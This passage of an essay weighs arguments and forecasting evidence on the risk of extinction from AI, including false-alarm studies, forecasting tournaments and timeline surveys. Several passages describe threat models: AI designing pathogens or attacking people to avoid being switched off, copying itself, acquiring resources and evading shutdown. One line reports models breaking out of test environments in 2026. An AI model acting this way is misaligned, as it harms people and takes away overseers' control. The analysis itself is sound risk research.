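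Critics of such exercises call them reference class tennis, because each side keeps answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others and that it helps to see which ones a given conclusion requires. Most of his classes do not support a chance of extinction above one in two, so Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty has to rest on arguments about AI itself. Anyone who puts the risk at one in a million also has to rely on such arguments.

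### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Skeptics could object that mammoths are irrelevant because the base-rate objection is about warnings. Hansen and Tickner studied warnings directly in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They examined 88 cases in which somebody had accused regulators of acting against an imaginary or very small danger, and accepted only four of the accusations.

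The study appeared in a report by the European Environment Agency. An earlier volume had described only warnings that governments wrongly ignored, such as those about asbestos. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions but received none they considered suitable. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, they named Y2K as a candidate for later study. Y2K is not among the 88 cases, which all concern health or the environment.

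| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| The danger was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| People raised an alarm, but regulators did not act | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution carried dangers of its own | 6 | Limits on nitrites in cured meat |
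| Regulators acted on a false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, food irradiation, and a corn disease. Hansen and Tickner judged acid rain and global warming, among other dangers, to be real, although the critics had dismissed both. The ozone layer also appears in the Irish Times column that mocked doomsday merchants.

The swine flu scare of 1976 is a better precedent for skeptics than anything on the casual list. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a virus similar to the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. Three theories about the timing of flu epidemics suggested that a new one was due. The experts whom President Gerald Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the program in December because the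 vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 recipients. By then, about 40 million people had received it.

These leading scientists had a plausible mechanism and a frightening precedent, but they were wrong. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible given what was known at the time. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, and the committee never properly discussed his idea. This is a reason to look for precautions that can be held in reserve, even when experts agree.

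Hansen and Tickner searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation," and they took most of their 88 cases from four books. Somebody had already called each of these warnings false, so the cases cannot show what share of all warnings are false. They do show that collections of supposed false alarms are unreliable. Critics of regulation had gone looking for false alarms, and at least 28 of their 88 examples were real dangers.

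Hansen and Tickner also counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists had later become highly confident that there was no danger. Their four false alarms therefore leave out the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because governments kept recommending the vaccine. The claim was false and did great harm, because frightened parents refused the vaccine. A skeptic interested in false warnings, whether or not a government believed them, should count it. If all eleven unregulated alarms were false, the total would rise from 4 to 15, which is still well below 28.

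The verdict on nuclear power is less convincing. Hansen and Tickner cited the expense and waste of reactors among their reasons for rejecting the claim that Americans had been too afraid of them, but the expense has no bearing on whether people exaggerated the danger of accidents. They also listed Three Mile Island as a separate case, so nuclear power appears twice. They admitted that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" goes further than a sample of this kind allows.

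### How much a warning is worth

As with Jacob Coxon's warning, how seriously to take a new warning depends on how much more often people warn when the danger is real than when it is not. Even a perfect count of false alarms would not show this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new technologies could cause a catastrophe, and the people who build the technologies raise an alarm about 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones.

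| | Builders warn | Builders do not warn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Safe** | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| **Total** | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

In this imaginary world, a warning raises the chance of danger from 2 percent to 14 percent, because 16 of the 114 warnings are true. Without a warning, the chance falls to less than half a percent. A columnist could still fill a book with the 98 false warnings and correctly write that most such warnings come to nothing.

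Suppose instead that the builders are nervous and warn about half of all safe technologies. They would then give 490 false warnings along with the 16 true ones, and a warning would raise the chance of danger only from 2 percent to about 3 percent. To tell which case is closer to reality, a skeptic would have to count the safe technologies that nobody warned about, which lists of foolish fears leave out. Nobody has made such a count for the engineers who build a technology, but most of them have probably never said that their product might kill everyone. If so, such a warning from AI researchers is stronger evidence of danger than the usual public alarm about a new invention.

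Some evidence suggests that the source of a warning is related to whether it proves true. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 about the health risks of technology. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* explains that he took the cases from Edward Lawless, an earlier researcher who had identified them as controversial. This is a much fairer sample than a list of failures. Mazur then used about 30 years of later knowledge to judge which warnings had been true. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing conventional work at established institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates.

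This finding only slightly strengthens the case of people who warn about AI. Many of them are respected scientists, but their predictions of extinction are not experimental results, unlike a toxicologist's finding of tumors in rats. The finding also rests on only 31 cases, all involving harms that doctors could later measure. It does at least undermine any argument that gives every past warning equal weight.

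### Doing without a reference class

Some people on both sides think that none of these numbers should persuade anyone. Yudkowsky, for example, argued in an online discussion that the outside view works well for questions like how long Christmas shopping will take, where a forecaster has a dozen past examples that differ from the new case no more than from each other. For a question about the world in 20 years, he said, there may be a hundred possible classes of past cases, and the choice among them determines the answer.

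Another participant replied with long-range cases where the outside view had done well. People had repeatedly expected growth to stop because coal, food or oil was running out. Anyone who ignored the details and looked at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly expected the economy to keep growing by 2 or 3 percent a year. Yudkowsky suspected that these examples were cherry-picked and offered counterexamples, such as nuclear weapons and the moon landing, where a rule that new things don't happen would have failed. The choice of 1800 also matters a great deal, because a forecaster in that year who looked at earlier 20-year periods would have expected hardly any growth and missed the Industrial Revolution.

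Yudkowsky's test is useful for kitchen renovations, but it needs an addition. Printing and a grain shortage have so little in common that AI may differ from both no more than they differ from each other. Read literally, the test would then put AI on the columnists' list only because the cases on it are so varied. A more important test is whether the cases are alike in whatever causes the harm. Kitchen renovations overrun for similar reasons, such as late deliveries and rotten pipes, but no common cause determined whether the fears about printing, Y2K and famine would come true.

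Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are skeptical of AI doom, write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking for trust in the forecaster's own judgment. They think all three fail for extinction by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class, so the difficulty is "a matter of degree, not kind." Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones. An insurer that switches from one set of past drivers to another may change its estimate of a customer's accident risk by perhaps 20 percent, which is tolerable. The choice was much less clear when forecasters wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, because they could compare it with failed negotiations,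 withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the choice far less clear still for extinction by AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but they answer that none of these can be used to tell whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

This is a strong objection to Freitas-Groff's percentages, though it slightly overstates the case. The spread of humans shows that a more capable species can take over the habitats of others without hating them, which is evidence against the claim that such an outcome is inconceivable. It does not support a particular figure, as the range from 0.1 to 50 percent shows.

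They argue that deduction fails because nobody has a reliable theory to reason from. They accept that physics lets us estimate the danger from large asteroids, but say that no similar law covers companies, governments and machines that do not exist yet.

A good record on ordinary questions proves little about a forecaster's judgment of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives any event less than a 1 percent chance, even when the true chance is one in a million. Nobody could tell from her record that she exaggerates remote dangers. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a forecaster without this flaw was better would take about a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

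#### The columnists' number goes too

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no suitable reference class exists, the base-rate objection fails along with the estimates it was meant to refute. A columnist cannot argue that extinction by AI is too unlike anything in the past for Evan Hubinger's 10 percent estimate to mean much, and then use printing and Y2K to argue that the chance is tiny. Past fears still show that experts make mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate the probability of extinction.

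Narayanan and Kapoor come close to the same inconsistency as the columnists, though they do not make the same argument. They say that even professional forecasters' low estimates may be vast overestimates and that nobody can know. They also say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development because these are unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. One of their readers objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the debate. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be sure that restrictions are unnecessary. That claim needs a separate defense, which Narayanan and Kapoor promised to give in a later essay.

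### Who has to prove what

Without a number, the dispute depends on who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want the government to restrict others. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, they say a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would certainly disadvantage many people to prevent a speculative harm. Because they consider the burden of evidence asymmetric, they examine only why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, not why forecasters might understate it.

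By contrast, the European Environment Agency argues in its report, as PreventionWeb summarizes it, that scientific uncertainty does not justify inaction when there is plausible evidence of potentially serious harm. Many laws already work this way. For example, a drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it, so patients don't have to prove that it is harmful. People who worry about AI can add that AI companies are exposing everyone to a risk that most people never agreed to take.

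Both principles are reasonable, though neither makes catastrophe more or less likely. They conflict because Narayanan and Kapoor want people to be free from needless government control, while the agency wants them to be free from dangers that others create.

When the question is what to believe, anyone who makes a definite claim has the burden of proof, whether the claim is Hubinger's 10 percent figure or that the danger is preposterous.

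It makes sense to ask for more evidence for policies that impose a larger burden. Requiring companies to report when a model breaks out of a test environment would burden them little, and it would be useful even if the only danger were ordinary computer crime. A worldwide halt to AI development would be far more disruptive, so its supporters need a much stronger case. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who objected to their essay accepted this but wanted the policies to help if the risk is high as well. A reporting rule alone might not meet that condition, because a report is useful only if somebody can still act on it.

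## What forecasting studies show about reasoning from base rates

Skeptics who accept that nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe may still defend the outside view, the habit of starting from past cases, by arguing that it usually produces better forecasts than reasoning only from the details. Psychologists have tested this claim for decades. It is largely true for everyday projects and for political events in the next year or two, but there is much less evidence for anything further off.

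### Theses, wars and elections

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's habit of underestimating how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work ran late. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured it by asking 37 students when they would finish their honors theses. On average, the students guessed just under five weeks and took almost eight. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they guessed about seven weeks.

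In another experiment, the same researchers had some students recall how long earlier assignments had taken. Recall alone did not help, and the students' predictions became roughly accurate only when they also had to work out what those experiences implied for the current assignment. This is good evidence for the outside view, because the students already knew the base rate and did better once they used it.

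The psychologist Philip Tetlock found something similar in politics. Between 1984 and 2003 he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts, who on average did worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. He and his colleagues later entered a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, and they called their best performers superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most earned the title by ranking in the top 2 percent in one year of the tournament. Superforecasters kept doing well in later years. Tetlock's team also found that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly a tenth. People learned to look for comparable past cases, but they also learned other techniques, so the improvement can't be attributed to base rates alone.

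These results cover short periods. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) notes that the average question in one large comparison stayed open for 214 days, and that most research on such forecasts covers no more than two years. It also cites a study in which Tetlock checked experts' predictions about slow changes in world politics, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, up to 25 years later. The experts were much less accurate than they were over two years, but on some questions they still beat a simple extrapolation of base rates, so knowing the details can help with predicting distant events too.

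Neither kind of research tests a forecast of human extinction. Someone making that forecast doesn't have dozens of past cases to learn from, as a student does with assignments, and won't soon find out whether she was right, as an election forecaster does.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, tried to apply these methods to extinction anyway. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and finally argued in mixed groups. The Institute paid for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

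The Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians, or middle answers:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI catastrophe** | | | |
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
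| AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| **Extinction by AI** | | | |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about one in 260, an eighth of the specialists' figure. But they still treated the danger as real. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by then, though only about half as likely to cause a catastrophe. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

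Many forecasters with low estimates doubted that an AI could kill nearly everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Another thought that even an AI with the sole goal of making paperclips would be unlikely to search every jungle village for raw material. Forecasters with higher estimates answered that an AI might design a pathogen or attack people to stop them from switching it off, and that it might need to succeed only once.

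The teams also discussed past predictions, but mostly predictions about when AI would arrive. One team cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose bold claims about human-level AI "didn't pan out." Another reported that two members wanted to give little weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky because of his incorrect predictions. If AI usually arrives later than its enthusiasts expect, extinction by a given date becomes less likely, but this argument is only about timing.

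#### Who took part, and what the Institute rewarded

The gap between the groups may partly reflect who took part. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Another reader quoted the full study's finding that about 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously. The experts who finished were therefore probably more worried than experts in general.

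Forecasters on the website Metaculus also have a strong record, and they estimated a 1.9 percent chance that AI would kill more than 95 percent of humanity by 2100. That is five times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, though it covers a slightly broader event.

The Institute could not wait until 2100 to pay participants, so on distant questions it rewarded them for predicting the other participants' answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This would support the skeptics if people who are better at predicting others' opinions are also better at predicting the distant future, but nobody knows whether they are. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting one another's answers, and many of them had discussed forecasts together for years.

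Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which group was right. An observer who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should then favor the superforecasters by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. It found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is a reason to be wary of the high estimates. But the same bias may have affected the superforecasters, who also couldn't soon be proved wrong about 2100 and hardly changed their views.

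### What the early results showed

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. Three of the four AI results were scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

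| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reading test (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The median superforecaster had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median specialist in 2030. Together, the four results favor the specialists. The odds would be about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but they are much lower because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. The results also count against the argument that AI usually disappoints its enthusiasts.

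The same caution worked well for clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, far less than the 320,000 the superforecasters had expected and the 600,000 the specialists had. Someone who assumed that every new technology moves more slowly than its experts expect would have done well on hydrogen but badly on AI.

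Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but still not better than the trend rule. This supports the outside view, though many questions asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such questions suit these rules.

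The two rules also disagree about AI. Suppose the best model's score on some test was 20 percent two years ago, 35 percent last year and 50 percent now. The no-change rule predicts 50 percent next year, and the trend rule predicts 65. Both rules take an outside view. A columnist who lists failed technology fears in effect uses the no-change rule, while many people who expect superintelligence soon use the trend rule. Since 2022, expecting no change in AI would have been a serious mistake.

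None of this shows who was right about extinction. The Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run danger. But that comparison combined questions about AI with ones about nuclear weapons and hydrogen, so it doesn't show whether people who forecast AI well were more worried. The specialists forecast AI more accurately and were more worried as a group, but four related results are weak evidence that they are right about extinction.

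### Eight weeks of argument

In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a few months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. The Institute tested this with a smaller group in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 percent. It also recruited 11 people it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. It defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

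The skeptics read essays on AI risk and questioned experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarize that person's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The skeptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI.

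Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the other side's arguments does not explain the gap, since both groups could summarize those arguments well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety also worried least. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may choose to learn about it. The skeptics in the Institute's study learned about it and remained unworried, but the Institute had chosen them partly for their low estimates, so they are not typical of people hearing the arguments for the first time.

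#### Where the two sides differed

The groups agreed more on other questions than on their headline forecasts. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically important kinds of thinking. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the death of half of humanity or widespread misery, the skeptics gave a 30 percent chance of disaster and the worried group gave 40 percent.

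They disagreed much more about timing. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and one of them cited Y2K as a case where theories of doom had little to do with reality. The worried group started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. But one worried participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out.

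Both sides accepted that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence," but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the worried group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside machines smarter than themselves.

The same disagreement affected how the two groups calculated the risk. One participant observed that skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried people list the things that must go right for it to survive. Someone who thinks extinction requires four steps, and gives each a 20 percent chance if the earlier ones happen, gets a 0.16 percent risk of extinction. Someone who thinks survival requires three steps, and gives each a 90 percent chance, gets a 27 percent risk. These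 figures are invented, but they are close to the two groups' real estimates, and neither depends on an extreme assumption about any single step.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* thought the worried group had the burden of proof because it predicts a break with history. Another reader added that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign of a bad argument. These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but the forecasting records come mostly from questions that settle within two years, and the two sides dispute whether they carry over to AI in 2100.

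#### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for events before the end of 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. The best candidate was a finding by METR or a similar evaluator that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a laboratory. The median skeptic gave this a 1 percent chance and the median worried participant 25 percent.

If it happened, the median skeptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. If it did not, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25 to about 23 percent. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between their estimates. The models that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 had done part of what the question describes, but it is easier for a model to gain access to a computer system than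 to keep running there while people try to shut it down.

The skeptics said they would learn more from superforecasters becoming worried than from almost any other event on the list. For the worried group, one of the most informative events would be well-known AI safety researchers halving their estimates, but the median skeptic would learn nothing from that. Each side trusts the judgment of people who reason as it does, which helps explain why eight weeks of discussion achieved so little.

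### New dates for powerful AI

Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The same people had been asked nine months earlier how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rate 7 and electricity rates 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as much as the experts' average, which rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

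The panel also forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. This implies about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The median superforecaster also said 80 percent but expected AGI in 2047.

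Even these forecasters may have underestimated the pace. METR measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the experts and superforecasters expected it to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

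A person can think AI will be at least as important as electricity without thinking it will kill everyone. The superforecasters took AI more seriously, but in the same survey, 70 percent of them still expected it to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58 percent of the experts.

A survey after the 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of how much the superforecasters' underestimate of the speed of AI progress affected their extinction estimates. The Institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI specialists' rose from 2 to 6 percent. By their own reasoning, superforecasters who expected AGI too late should have given a figure up to about four times as high. But even under that assumption, the specialists' median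 estimate was six times the superforecasters'.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked its panel about the danger more directly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about the chance that AI directly kills more than 10 percent of humanity. For many of the survey's questions, forecasters had to assume a particular pace of AI progress. When two people assume the same pace and still give different answers, they must disagree about how dangerous the technology is or how well people would respond to it.
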